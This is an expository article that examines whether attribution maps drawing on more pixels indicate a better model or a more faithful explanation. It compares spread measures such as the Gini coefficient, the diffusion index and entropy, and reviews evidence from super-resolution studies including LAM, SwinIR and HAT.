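# Attribution spread: does a prediction that draws on more pixels indicate a better model or a more faithful explanation?

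## What does it mean that more pixels contribute, and how is it counted?

An attribution map is an array of numbers, the same size as an input image, that scores each pixel's contribution to one output of a model. The output might be a classifier's score for the label "dog", or the presence of an edge in a picture that a network has enlarged. Researchers usually show the map as a heatmap laid over the image. Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* lists "saliency map", "sensitivity map" and "pixel attribution map" among the other names for an attribution map.

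The maps exist because nobody can follow the millions of arithmetic steps between a photograph and a neural network's answer. A developer who sees that a classifier's high scores fall mostly on the background rather than the animal has a reason to recheck the training data. A doctor can see which part of a scan led a network to its diagnosis.

Attribution spread describes how widely an attribution map's scores extend over the image, and concentration is the opposite. For a photo of a dog, one map can place nearly all of the total score on a patch around the muzzle, while another distributes it over fur, grass and sky. Some researchers interpret a wide spread as a sign of a better model, while others grade explanations partly on how narrow they are. Both interpretations depend on how the map was computed and how the pixels were counted.

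### How the pixels get their scores

The simplest map is the plain gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, motivated it with a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds everything up:

S(I) = w·I + b

Here I is the image, S the score for one class, w the list of weights and b a constant. In such a model the size of a pixel's weight is its importance, and there is nothing further to explain. A deep network has no fixed weight for each pixel. Close to any particular image I₀, though, a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels:

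w = ∂S/∂I, evaluated at I₀

One backward pass through the network, the same procedure used in training, computes the derivatives of the class score with respect to all the pixels at once. Simonyan and colleagues then took the absolute value at each pixel and, for colour images, kept the largest value across the three channels. A high value means that a small change to that pixel would change the class score a lot.

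An input can contribute to a network's output even when a small change to that input has no effect. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a one-variable network, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat, so the gradient at x = 2 is zero. A gradient map therefore assigns no attribution to the only input, although moving it from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. This effect, usually called saturation, matters for spread because pixels that a network relies on can vanish from a gradient map when the network's output has levelled off.

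Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed in response, compares the image with a baseline: an input x′ that stands for the absence of information, typically an all-black image. The method moves along the straight line from the baseline to the real image x, so that the picture gradually brightens from black, and collects the gradient at every point on the way. The score of pixel i is

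IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where F is the model's output and α runs from 0 (baseline) to 1 (image). In practice a sum over 20 to 300 evenly spaced points replaces the integral. On the one-variable network the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second half. The average is ½, the distance travelled is 2, and the score comes out at 1, which is exactly how much the output rose.

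That agreement is general. The scores of integrated gradients always add up to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline:

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. If a classifier gives a black image 0.02 for "dog" and the photograph 0.92, the pixel scores sum to the difference, 0.90. We can then treat each pixel's score as a share of that total, although negative scores complicate this, as discussed below.

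The spread also depends on the baseline. Because of the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ, a pixel with the same value in the image and the baseline scores zero, however the network uses it. With a black baseline, the black parts of a photograph cannot add to the spread.

Mathematical requirements don't settle how widely the scores should spread, either. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, sets out the axioms that single out integrated gradients on the straight-line path, and notes that each proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of the function min(x₁, x₂), whose output rises from 0 to 1 between the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 3). Integrated gradients credits the whole rise to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the path. The Shapley–Shubik method switches the inputs on one at a time, in every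 possible order, and averages the results, which gives each input ½. Both sets of scores add up to the change in output, although the first credits only one input and the second credits both. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either is "somewhat subjective".

Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, works at a coarser scale. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed it for convolutional networks, which pass an image through layers of small filters. Each filter in a layer produces a feature map, a grid that records how strongly the filter responded at each place. Grad-CAM stops at the last of these layers, where the filters respond to things like object parts and still keep track of position. It takes the gradient of the class score y with respect to each feature map Aᵏ and averages that gradient over all Z positions of the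 grid, which yields one weight per feature map:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

It then adds up the feature maps with these weights and sets negative totals to zero:

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ)

Selvaraju and colleagues discard the negative values, which they argue probably belong to other classes in the image. The result for the classifier VGG-16 is a 14 by 14 grid, which interpolation stretches to the size of the image. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, each cell corresponds to a block of 256 pixels. A Grad-CAM map therefore cannot show that a network used a thin line or a single bright dot, and the grid sets a minimum for the map's spread. The averaging step can also merge several objects of one class, as Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) point out for satellite images in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*.

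### A better model, a faithful map, a readable map

There are two separate claims about spread. The first is that a wider spread shows a better model. Gu and Dong (2020), in *Interpreting Super-Resolution Networks with Local Attribution Maps*, argued for this in super-resolution, the task of reconstructing a high-resolution image from a low-resolution one. They used a variant of integrated gradients that they built for the purpose. The second claim is that a wider spread shows a more faithful explanation, meaning one closer to what the model does. Much of the literature on explanations tends toward the opposite view and treats a narrow map as better.

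Testing whether a wider attribution map indicates a better model requires comparing networks on the same image with the same attribution method, while testing whether it indicates a more faithful explanation requires comparing methods on the same image and network. A single wide map supports neither claim, because its width may come from the network, the method or the image.

Three qualities are at stake, and everyday words like "good" or "clear" run them together.

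Model quality is how well the model does its task, including on data unlike its training data. Measures of it include accuracy for classifiers and peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) for super-resolution, both computed without attribution maps. PSNR measures, in decibels, how closely a reconstruction matches the original.

Faithfulness is the degree to which a map reflects what the model uses. In *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020) test it by replacing a random set of input features with baseline values and recording how far the output falls. They repeat this for many sets of the same size, then correlate the fall in output with the sum of the scores that the map gave the features in each set. The map counts as faithful if the correlation is high.

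Comprehensibility is how easily a person can understand an explanation, whether or not it is faithful. Bhatt and colleagues treat it as a separate criterion and point out that a map that gives every feature the same score would be complex even if it were perfectly faithful. Selvaraju and colleagues write that a fully faithful explanation of a deep network would be the entire description of the network, which nobody could read.

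One of their experiments shows that a poor model can still produce good maps. They trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using pictures from an image search engine. The classifier did well on other pictures from the search engine but reached only 82% accuracy on a more balanced test. Grad-CAM maps put the high scores on faces and hairstyles. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added male nurses and female doctors to the training set, keeping its total size the same, accuracy on the balanced test rose to 90%. This improvement is decent evidence that the first maps were faithful. They were also easy to read, but the model was poor, so judging it by the quality of its maps would have been a mistake.

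Maps can still carry information about model quality. In another experiment by Selvaraju and colleagues, 54 crowd workers compared maps from VGG-16 and from AlexNet, an older and less accurate network, on images that both had classified correctly. On a scale from −2 to +2, where positive numbers favour VGG-16, the average rating was 1.27 for maps from Guided Grad-CAM, a sharpened version of Grad-CAM, and 1.00 for maps from guided backpropagation, a variant of the plain gradient. The workers could pick out the better network with either method, but the strength of their preference changed with the method even though the networks stayed the same. The researchers did not record whether spread affected the ratings.

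Sundararajan and colleagues looked for an experiment to rank attribution methods, but found none that could distinguish between three reasons a map might look wrong. The model may be using the wrong pixels, the method may be reporting the wrong pixels, or deleting pixels may have produced an image so odd that the network's reaction to it means little. They turned to axioms for that reason.

### Ways of counting

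Suppose the map exists and somebody wants one number for its spread. Nearly all the measures in use begin by dropping the signs and dividing each score by the total, so that the scores become shares that add up to 1:

pᵢ = |gᵢ| / Σⱼ |gⱼ|

where gᵢ is the score of pixel i.

The most direct measure counts the pixels whose score exceeds a threshold. With the threshold at zero, it is the number of non-zero scores, which Nguyen and Martínez (2020) use as their basic measure of complexity in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*. This number is nearly useless on real maps, because almost every pixel has some tiny score. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, object that it treats an infinitesimal value like a large one and breaks down completely in the presence of noise. A higher threshold avoids this, but the count then depends on the threshold chosen. Selvaraju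 and colleagues used 15% of the maximum score when they drew boxes around objects. Setting the threshold at a percentile doesn't help, because the top 5% of pixels make up the same share of every map.

A different approach fixes the share of the total and asks how many pixels it takes to get there. One ranks the pixels from the highest score down and adds them up until the sum reaches, say, 80%. Munoz, da Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics*, define it for input features in general, as a proportion of all features:

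FI(α) = (smallest k such that the k largest shares sum to at least α) / n

where n is the number of features and α is now the chosen share. The same paper has a metric called "feature importance spread", and its name invites a mistake. It measures the distance from a perfectly even distribution, so a high value means that importance is concentrated. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (2022) applies an 80% rule to concepts inside a network in place of pixels, and treats the count as the amount of work a person must do to understand a prediction.

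The Gini coefficient comes from economics, where it measures inequality of income. Applied to a map, it measures inequality among pixel scores:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |gᵢ − gⱼ| / (2n²ḡ)

Here the gᵢ are the pixels' absolute scores, ḡ is their mean and n is the number of pixels. The numerator compares every pixel's score with every other's. If all scores are equal, every difference is zero and so is G. If only one pixel has a nonzero score, G is 1 − 1/n, which is close to 1 for any real image. Hurley and Rickard compared fifteen measures of concentration against six desirable properties, and only the Gini coefficient had all six. One of these properties is that moving part of a large score to a small one lowers the measure.

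Gu and Dong turned it upside down and rescaled it, so that a larger number means a wider map. They call the result the diffusion index:

DI = (1 − G) × 100

If k of the n pixels share the total score equally and the rest have none, the DI is 100 × k/n. A DI of 13 therefore means that the scores are as unequal as they would be if 13% of the pixels contributed equally and the rest contributed nothing.

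Entropy comes from information theory. Bhatt and colleagues define the complexity of an explanation as the entropy of the shares:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

It is 0 when one pixel holds everything and reaches its maximum, ln n, when all pixels are equal. An entropy of 5.3 means little to most people, and taking the exponential makes it readable:

effective number of pixels = exp(H)

The exponential of the entropy, exp(H), is the number of equally important pixels that would give the same entropy. Ecologists use the same quantity to express a habitat's diversity as an effective number of species. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses it to count the features that a network represents, and places it in a family called Hill numbers, where a setting q controls how much small shares matter. The Hill number is the count of non-zero entries at q = 0, exp(H) at q = 1, and 1/Σᵢ pᵢ² at q = 2. The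 version at q = 2 gives small shares much less weight.

### Three maps of four pixels

Even for an image of four pixels, these measures can rank the same two maps differently by width. Map A has the scores (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), with one dominant pixel and three weak ones. Map B gives each pixel 0.25. Map C has the scores (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), with all the attribution split equally between two pixels.

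For A, only the differences between 0.7 and 0.1 are nonzero. There are three such pairs, and the formula counts each twice, so the numerator is 6 × 0.6 = 3.6. The denominator is 2 × 16 × 0.25 = 8, which gives G = 0.45 and DI = 55. For C, the numerator is 8 × 0.5 = 4, so G = 0.50 and DI = 50. The entropy of A is 0.94, and exp(0.94) is about 2.56. The entropy of C is ln 2, and exp(ln 2) is exactly 2.

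| Measure | Map A | Map B | Map C | Wider of A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels above half the maximum | 1 | 4 | 2 | C |
| Pixels above 15% of the maximum | 1 | 4 | 2 | C |
| Pixels above 10% of the maximum | 4 | 4 | 2 | A |
| Pixels needed for 60% of the total | 1 | 3 | 2 | C |
| Pixels needed for 80% of the total | 2 | 4 | 2 | equal |
| Pixels needed for 90% of the total | 3 | 4 | 2 | A |
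| Gini coefficient | 0.45 | 0 | 0.50 | A |
| Diffusion index | 55 | 100 | 50 | A |
| Effective number of pixels | 2.56 | 4 | 2 | A |

B is at least as wide as A and C on every measure. Which of A and C is wider depends on the measure. A is wider by the diffusion index and the effective number, but C is wider by the count of pixels above half the maximum. Lowering the threshold from 15% to 10% of the maximum reverses their order, and so does raising the required share from 60% to 90%. All of these numbers are correct, because A has more pixels with some score, C has more pixels with a high score, and "more pixels contribute" can mean either.

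A full-sized image has thousands of faint pixels, and the measures disagree more as that number grows. Suppose one of 10,000 pixels holds half of the total and the other 9,999 share the rest equally. Only one pixel lies above half the maximum, the q = 2 Hill number is 4, and the effective number of pixels is 200. The diffusion index is 50, the same as for a map spread evenly over 5,000 of the pixels, and reaching 80% of the total takes 6,001 pixels. The map alone does not show whether the faint half is real evidence, which would make the large counts fair, or noise from the attribution method, in which case they mostly measure that noise.

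### The same map in a larger frame

Adding four pixels with a score of zero to map A, such as a strip of empty sky that a tighter crop would have removed, changes the map to (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0, 0, 0, 0). The diffusion index drops from 55 to 27.5, even though the model uses exactly what it used before. The effective number of pixels stays at 2.56 because a share of zero adds nothing to the entropy.

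The halving is no accident of these numbers. Hurley and Rickard write the Gini coefficient in an equivalent form, with the scores sorted from smallest to largest:

G = 1 − 2 Σₖ p₍ₖ₎ × (n − k + ½)/n

Adding m zeros raises both n and the rank k of every original pixel by m, so the term n − k + ½ stays the same and only the denominator n changes. The diffusion index therefore shrinks by the factor n/(n + m), here 4/8. Hurley and Rickard count this among the virtues of the Gini coefficient, because adding people with no money to a population does make its wealth more unequal. But it also makes diffusion indices from different crops or image sizes incomparable without adjustment. If all the nonzero scores lie in the central quarter of an image, for example, cropping to that quarter multiplies the index by four.

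The effective number has the opposite weakness, because it rises with resolution even when the picture shows nothing new. If we enlarge map A so that each pixel becomes four, each with a quarter of the original score, the effective number goes from 2.56 to about 10.2, while the diffusion index stays at 55 because the proportions are unchanged. The diffusion index behaves like a share of the image and the effective number like a count, so reading one as the other is misleading. Multiplying the diffusion index by n/100 turns it into a count too, which for map A is 2.2 pixels with or without the strip of sky.

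Other choices before the count have similar effects. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky et al., 2026) compares 13 attribution methods on scanned documents, using metrics that include a threshold fraction, entropy and a Gini-based score. Some of the methods score whole blocks and others score single pixels, and the coarser maps come out as less complex for that reason alone. The study therefore sums all scores over the same words and image patches before computing any metric. But grouping also changes the numbers. Merging neighbouring pixels in map A into pairs turns it into (0.8, 0.2) and raises its diffusion index from 55 to 70.

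The count also depends on how scores are turned into shares. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026), which scores words in a language model's vocabulary, computes entropy after a softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their sum. On the four-pixel maps, the softmax at its default setting gives an effective number of 3.84 for A and 3.88 for C. This reverses their order in the table, and both values are close to the maximum of 4, because the softmax gives even a zero score a sizeable share.

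### What none of these numbers contains

Every measure in the table depends only on the list of scores, so rearranging the pixels does not change the result. Hurley and Rickard state this as a basic condition that all the measures they compared satisfy. The diffusion index of map C is 50 whether its two strong pixels are neighbours or in opposite corners. These measures therefore can't show whether a network draws on distant parts of the image. The effective receptive field, the part of the input that measurably influences a given unit of a network, is a separate quantity that does have a position and an extent. Some other measures of spread also take position into account. For example, *Semiotic Aggregation in Deep Learning* (2021) computes a spatial entropy of Grad-CAM maps from pairs of pixels at given distances, because ordinary entropy treats pixels as independent. The benchmarks that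 compare explanations have mostly stayed with the simpler measures.

The measures above also ignore sign. In an integrated-gradients map, a negative score means that the pixel lowered the output relative to the baseline. The map (0.5, −0.5, 0, 0) has the same spread as map C by every one of them, even though the two pixels in C together raised the output by 1 and the two in the other map cancelled, leaving the output unchanged. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero before the count, which would leave one pixel where absolute values leave two. So some studies count evidence against the answer as "contributing" and others exclude it. Combining two explanations can also widen the result without any change in the model. In a small example from Bhatt and colleagues, averaging the maps (−1, 0) and (0, 1) gives (−0.5, 0.5), which raises entropy from its minimum to its maximum.

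Measures of spread also don't depend on whether the scores are right. Randomly shuffling any map's scores among its pixels removes the map's connection to the model but leaves every measure of spread unchanged. Real disagreements between maps are less extreme but hard to settle. Molnar's chapter shows a photograph of a dog with a book, which VGG-16 labels "greyhound" with a probability of 35%. The plain gradient highlights the dog and some areas around the book, while Grad-CAM highlights only the area of the book. We can calculate a diffusion index and an effective number of pixels for each map, but neither figure helps us decide which map to believe. Nguyen and Martínez propose a measure that does depend on the model, called effective complexity. It is the smallest number of top-ranked features that one must keep so that the expected loss in the model's performance stays within a chosen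 tolerance. Calculating it requires many extra runs of the model on altered inputs, and the result is subject to the problems that altering inputs causes.

The measures also may not capture how easy an explanation is to understand, which is what explanation researchers usually want from them. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a survey of the properties people want explanations to have, calls the entropy measure convenient to compute but cautions that it may not match how people think of complexity. A solid disc of a thousand equally bright pixels has high entropy but is easy to take in at a glance.

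### One coefficient, two verdicts

In super-resolution, Gu and Dong read a low Gini coefficient as a sign that the network has drawn on more pixels, which they link to better reconstructions. In explanation benchmarks, the same coefficient is usually called "sparseness", and a high value is considered better. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a higher sparseness score as lower complexity, "which is desirable". *Finding the right XAI method* (2023), a guide for climate scientists, explains that concise maps are supposed to be easier to interpret and to contain less noise. *NObSP* (2026) still reads higher sparseness as a more focused explanation, but cautions that no single metric is neutral between families of attribution methods.

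Super-resolution research uses the spread to judge networks, while sparseness benchmarks use it to judge explanations, so the verdicts do not strictly contradict each other. But it is easy to get a number's meaning backwards by interpreting it the way the other field does. If two networks had produced maps A and C for the same image, the super-resolution reading would favour the network behind A, because A has the lower Gini coefficient (0.45, compared with 0.50 for C). A sparseness benchmark would favour the method behind C if the maps had come from two attribution methods applied to the same network.

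## Why did super-resolution researchers take more pixels as a sign of a better network?

Super-resolution researchers have reason to expect that using more pixels helps. A network that enlarges an image four times in each direction must produce 16 output pixels for every input pixel, and many different sharp images shrink to the same small one. If a building's window bars are narrower than one input pixel, shrinking the photograph turns them into flat grey or into a false pattern of wider stripes (aliasing). That patch no longer shows how many bars there were or which way they ran.

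Detail lost from the patch when the photograph was shrunk may survive elsewhere in the image. For example, the same bars can appear larger on a nearer part of the façade. *HMANet* (Chu, Dou and colleagues, 2024) points out that texture units often recur at regular intervals, so a network can use one occurrence as a reference for reconstructing another. A network that uses only a few pixels around the patch cannot do this. A wide attribution map might therefore mean that the network has found the reference, but this argument applies only to images with repeated texture.

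### From integrated gradients to the local attribution map

Gu and Dong built the local attribution map (LAM) to find out which input pixels a super-resolution network uses. Like integrated gradients, LAM collects derivatives along a path from a baseline image to the real one, but it explains a different output and uses a different baseline and path.

A classifier has a single score to explain, whereas a super-resolution network produces a whole image. Gu and Dong therefore look only at a 16 by 16 patch in the centre of the enlarged image, which corresponds to 4 by 4 pixels of the input, and reduce it to one number with a gradient detector:

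D(I) = Σ ∇ᵢⱼ I, summed over the pixels (i, j) of the patch

Here ∇ᵢⱼ I is the image gradient, the change in brightness from one pixel to its neighbours, not the derivatives that attribution methods compute. D is large when the patch contains edges and texture. They argue that explaining the patch's raw brightness would be less useful because it closely follows the brightness of the input at the same place.

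D measures how much edge and texture the network draws, without comparing it to the original high-resolution image. The LAM map therefore shows which input pixels drove that texture even when the texture is wrong, such as stripes that run in the wrong direction.

For the baseline, Gu and Dong replaced the usual black image with a blurred copy of the input:

I′ = ω(σ) ⊗ I

where ω(σ) is a Gaussian blur of width σ and ⊗ stands for applying it to the image. A black baseline lowers the detector's value merely by dimming everything. Blurring keeps colour and brightness and removes the fine detail, which is what super-resolution is about.

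The path then sharpens the picture step by step:

γ(α) = ω(σ − ασ) ⊗ I

At α = 0 the image has its full blur, and at α = 1 it is the actual input. Gu and Dong preferred this to mixing the two images in changing proportions, because such mixtures contain artefacts and do not look like natural images. The score of input pixel i is

LAMᵢ = ∫₀¹ [∂D(F(γ(α)))/∂γ(α)ᵢ] × [∂γ(α)ᵢ/∂α] dα

where F is the network. The first factor is the sensitivity of the patch's edges to pixel i at that stage of sharpening, and the second is the rate at which pixel i itself is changing. A sum over 100 steps approximates the integral well enough. As with integrated gradients, the scores add up to the difference between the detector's values for the real input and for the baseline.

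The choice of baseline affects the spread here too. Smooth areas such as clear sky hardly change under blurring, so their pixels score close to zero, while a picture full of texture has many pixels that can score. Gu and Dong found the widest maps on images with regular stripes and grids. They also found that networks drew little on complex content such as people and animals, and took this as a limit of the networks. The attribution method could also cause some of the difference between images.

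### Forty-eight networks and 150 hard images

Gu and Dong computed the diffusion index (DI) of each map and asked whether networks with a higher DI reconstruct images better.

They wanted hard test images, since nearly every network can enlarge a flat wall. They cut more than 30,000 sub-images of 256 by 256 pixels from two standard collections, DIV2K and Urban100, and had several networks reconstruct them at four times enlargement. They kept images with a low average PSNR and large differences between networks, removed duplicates and unidentifiable content by hand, and adjusted the framing so that the central patch showed something meaningful. That left 150 images with an average PSNR of 20.87 dB, compared with 28.59 dB for DIV2K and 24.12 dB for Urban100.

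The 48 networks were 18 designs from the literature and 30 resized versions of two of those designs. The resized networks were 15 versions of FSRCNN, a small early convolutional network, and 15 of EDSR, a deeper one with residual connections, which add a layer's input back to its output. All 48 had the same training settings.

Gu and Dong fitted one straight line to the logarithm of DI against PSNR and another against LPIPS, a score designed to follow human judgements of similarity. The correlations exceeded 0.8, with p-values below 10⁻¹², so networks with wider maps tended to do better on these images. They concluded that finding ways to benefit from a wider range of pixels was an important direction for future work.

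They also listed ten of the networks individually:

| Network | Receptive field (input pixels) | DI | PSNR on the 150 images (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSRCNN | 17 × 17 | 0.80 | 20.30 |
| CARN | 45 × 45 | 1.81 | 21.27 |
| EDSR | 75 × 75 | 2.98 | 20.96 |
| MSRN | 107 × 107 | 3.19 | 21.39 |
| RNAN | whole image | 13.24 | 21.91 |
| RFDN | whole image | 13.21 | 21.40 |
| RRDBNet | 703 × 703 | 13.42 | 20.96 |
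| IMDN | whole image | 14.64 | 21.23 |
| RCAN | whole image | 16.60 | 22.20 |
| SAN | whole image | 18.64 | 22.55 |

The receptive field is the region of the input that could influence an output pixel. At four times enlargement, the inputs are 64 by 64, or 4,096 pixels, so a DI of 0.80 corresponds to about 33 equally contributing pixels and a DI of 18.64 to about 764. Even networks whose receptive field covers the whole image have a DI below 20. Gu and Dong inferred that existing networks' receptive fields were already large enough and that enlarging them further would achieve little.

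### What else could produce the correlation

In the table, EDSR and RRDBNet tie at 20.96 dB, although RRDBNet's DI is four and a half times as high. CARN and IMDN are 0.04 dB apart, but their DIs differ by a factor of eight. MSRN and RFDN are 0.01 dB apart, and their DIs differ by a factor of four. Networks with nearly the same DI can also perform very differently. RRDBNet, RFDN and RNAN all have a DI between 13.2 and 13.5, but their PSNR ranges from 20.96 to 21.91 dB. For a single image, a gain of 0.95 dB corresponds to about 20% less squared error.

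Across these ten networks, the correlation between log DI and PSNR is 0.71. It falls to 0.52 without FSRCNN, which is lowest on both. Ten networks are too few to overturn a result based on 48, but fifteen of the 48 are versions of FSRCNN, and they may well raise the full correlation in the same way.

Gu and Dong say that networks such as RFDN and RNAN use information more efficiently than RRDBNet, which may be true. But if a good result with a wide map counts as a benefit of width, and a better result at the same width counts as efficiency, then the DI no longer predicts which network will do well.

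Network size is the obvious alternative explanation. A deeper network has a larger receptive field and can compute more complicated functions, so depth could raise both DI and PSNR without either causing the other. In the resized versions of FSRCNN, greater depth and greater width both raised DI and PSNR. In the EDSR versions, more layers also raised both, but more feature maps per layer brought no corresponding improvement, which Gu and Dong attribute to the difficulty of training large networks under the same conditions. Size alone therefore does not account for the results, but depth still might. Separating the effect of depth from that of spread would require comparing networks of equal depth and capacity whose attribution maps differ in spread, which the study did not do.

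The choice of images also affects the correlation. Selecting images on which networks disagree favours pictures where some networks use a clue that others don't, and repeated texture is a likely source of such clues. This is a reasonable way to study the clue, but it makes the correlation a poor guide to ordinary images. For example, SAN leads RCAN by 0.35 dB on the 150 images. *Activating More Pixels in Image Super-Resolution Transformer* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) lists published scores for all of Urban100 in which RCAN leads by 0.03 dB, although those scores come from separately trained copies of the two networks.

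Gu and Dong also noticed that some networks used a wide range of pixels and still got the texture wrong. In one example, SAN and DRLN both drew on distant parts of the image and reconstructed the wrong pattern. Gu and Dong wrote that such models had not used the additional information effectively.

Later papers were less cautious. *SwinFIR* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) cites LAM as demonstrating that global information is essential for super-resolution because it "can activate more pixels", though LAM had demonstrated only a correlation. On one image from Urban100, SwinFIR's map was wider than those of two rival networks. But Zhang and colleagues had also changed the loss function, the data augmentation and the size of the attention windows, and averaged the weights of several saved models, so SwinFIR's higher PSNR can't be credited to its wider reach alone.

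### A better network without a wider map

Chen and colleagues found a counterexample when they applied LAM to SwinIR, a transformer. Transformers are built on self-attention, in which each position in the image collects information from other positions and weights them by how well their contents match. Comparing every position with every other would take a lot of computation, so SwinIR compares positions only within 8-by-8-position windows and shifts the windows between layers.

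On Urban100 at fourfold enlargement, SwinIR reaches 27.45 dB and RCAN, a convolutional network, reaches 26.82 dB. Chen and colleagues expected the LAM maps to show that SwinIR does better because it draws on more pixels. Instead, SwinIR used no more of the image than RCAN, and in their illustrated example it used less. They described this as "in contradiction with our common sense".

Part of SwinIR's lead over RCAN comes from differences in training. RCAN was trained only on DIV2K, while SwinIR was trained on DF2K, which adds a second collection of photographs. RCAN-it, a version of RCAN trained on the larger dataset with an improved procedure, scores 27.16 dB. That closes more than half of the original 0.63 dB gap without switching to a transformer, but SwinIR still leads by 0.29 dB.

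Chen and colleagues kept the link between spread and quality. They concluded that SwinIR must be better at turning a given amount of information into an image, and that it would do better still if it used more. One could instead conclude that spread is a poor way to compare networks of different designs. They noted that on some images SwinIR produced wrong textures where RCAN did not, and blamed SwinIR's limited range. They tested this claim by building the Hybrid Attention Transformer (HAT).

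HAT can draw on more of the image than SwinIR in three ways. Its attention windows are 16 by 16, so attention at each position covers 256 positions, compared with 64 in SwinIR. An overlapping cross-attention block adds information from a margin around each window. A channel attention block, similar to the one in RCAN, averages each feature map over the whole image and uses the averages to strengthen some feature maps and weaken others.

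### What HAT changed besides its spread

Chen and colleagues added the changes one at a time. They also enlarged SwinIR without extending its windows, which controls for network size, as the 48-network study did not. All scores below are for Urban100 at fourfold upscaling.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Multiply-adds (billions) | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwinIR, 8 × 8 windows | 11.9 | 53.6 | 27.45 |
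| SwinIR enlarged, version L1 | 24.0 | 104.4 | 27.53 |
| SwinIR enlarged, version L2 | 23.1 | 102.4 | 27.58 |
| SwinIR, 16 × 16 windows | 12.1 | 63.8 | 27.81 |
| 16 × 16 windows and overlapping block | 13.7 | 74.7 | 27.91 |
| 16 × 16 windows and channel attention block | 19.2 | 92.8 | 27.91 |
| HAT (16 × 16 windows and both blocks) | 20.8 | 103.7 | 27.97 |

The larger windows gained 0.36 dB with 19% more computation and hardly any more parameters. Doubling the size of SwinIR without changing its windows gained only 0.08 to 0.13 dB, so model size can't explain the effect of the windows.

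The gain was also larger on repetitive images, as the argument from repeated textures predicts. The larger windows added only 0.03 dB on BSD100, a collection of general photographs, but twelve times as much on Urban100, which is full of façades and grids. On the one patch that Chen and colleagues illustrate, the network with larger windows also drew on many more pixels. Comparing the two window sizes gives good evidence that access to more of the image helps a network when the image is repetitive. It is much better evidence than a correlation across unrelated designs, because nearly everything else stayed the same.

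Extending the reach further did not consistently raise PSNR. The cross-attention block's overlap ratio sets how far the region it collects from extends beyond the window. Raising the ratio from 0 to 0.75 enlarges that region from 16 by 16 to 28 by 28 positions. PSNR was 27.85 dB with no overlap, 27.81 dB at a ratio of 0.25, 27.91 dB at 0.5 and 27.86 dB at 0.75, a spread of only 0.10 dB.

The results for the two added blocks show that spread and performance can be only loosely connected. Each block alone raised PSNR by 0.10 dB, but in the illustrated example the overlapping block widened the map moderately, while the channel attention block extended it to almost the full image. With both blocks, the map had the highest DI, but PSNR on that example was slightly lower than with the overlapping block alone. Chen and colleagues pointed out that the full model still had the highest SSIM, a measure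 of structural similarity, and produced the clearest textures.

Channel attention may widen the map so much because every pixel enters the average of a feature map and can therefore slightly influence the whole output. Thousands of these faint contributions raise the DI just as a smaller number of strong ones would, although they are very different from finding a matching window frame on the other side of the building. The averages do seem to help a little. Removing the channel attention from its block but keeping the block's convolutions lowered HAT's PSNR from 27.97 to 27.92 dB. There also seems to be a limit to how much the block should contribute, since a weight of 0.01, the smallest nonzero value tried, worked best, and a weight of 1 lowered PSNR to 27.86 dB.

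HAT as a whole is 0.39 dB better than the better of the two enlarged SwinIRs, with about the same amount of computation. So Chen and colleagues were right that SwinIR would improve if it drew on more distant pixels. But the evidence for this is the PSNR measured after a controlled change, and the maps add little to it. The paper gives diffusion indices (DI) only for individual examples, so it's unclear whether DI would have ranked the variants correctly over a whole test set. Training data made as large a difference as the windows did. Pre-training HAT on ImageNet's 1.28 million images raised its PSNR from 27.97 to 28.37 dB with no change to the design.

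Chu and colleagues took the same approach further in HMANet, whose grid attention compares positions at regular intervals across the image. In their examples, HMANet has a higher DI than both SwinIR and HAT, and they attribute its better images to this wider use of pixels. HMANet raised PSNR on Urban100 from 27.81 to 28.42 dB, but it has 69.9 million parameters, while the baseline, a SwinIR with 16 by 16 windows, has 12.1 million. They did not include an enlarged baseline, as Chen and colleagues did, so it is unknown how much of the gain comes from the longer reach.

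### The diffusion index as supporting evidence

In 2025 and 2026, LAM maps and diffusion indices typically appear in papers that introduce a new network, in a figure covering a few images. *MRI super-resolution reconstruction using efficient diffusion probabilistic model with residual shifting* (2025) compares two versions of a network for medical scans, one with transformer blocks of the kind SwinIR uses and one without. The version with the blocks has wider maps for a chosen region in a brain scan and in a pelvis scan, and the paper attributes that version's better results to the broader range of information. Its SSIM on the brain scans was 2.22% higher, but the difference in PSNR was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Replacing the blocks changed much more than the range, so the maps can't identify the cause of the improvement.

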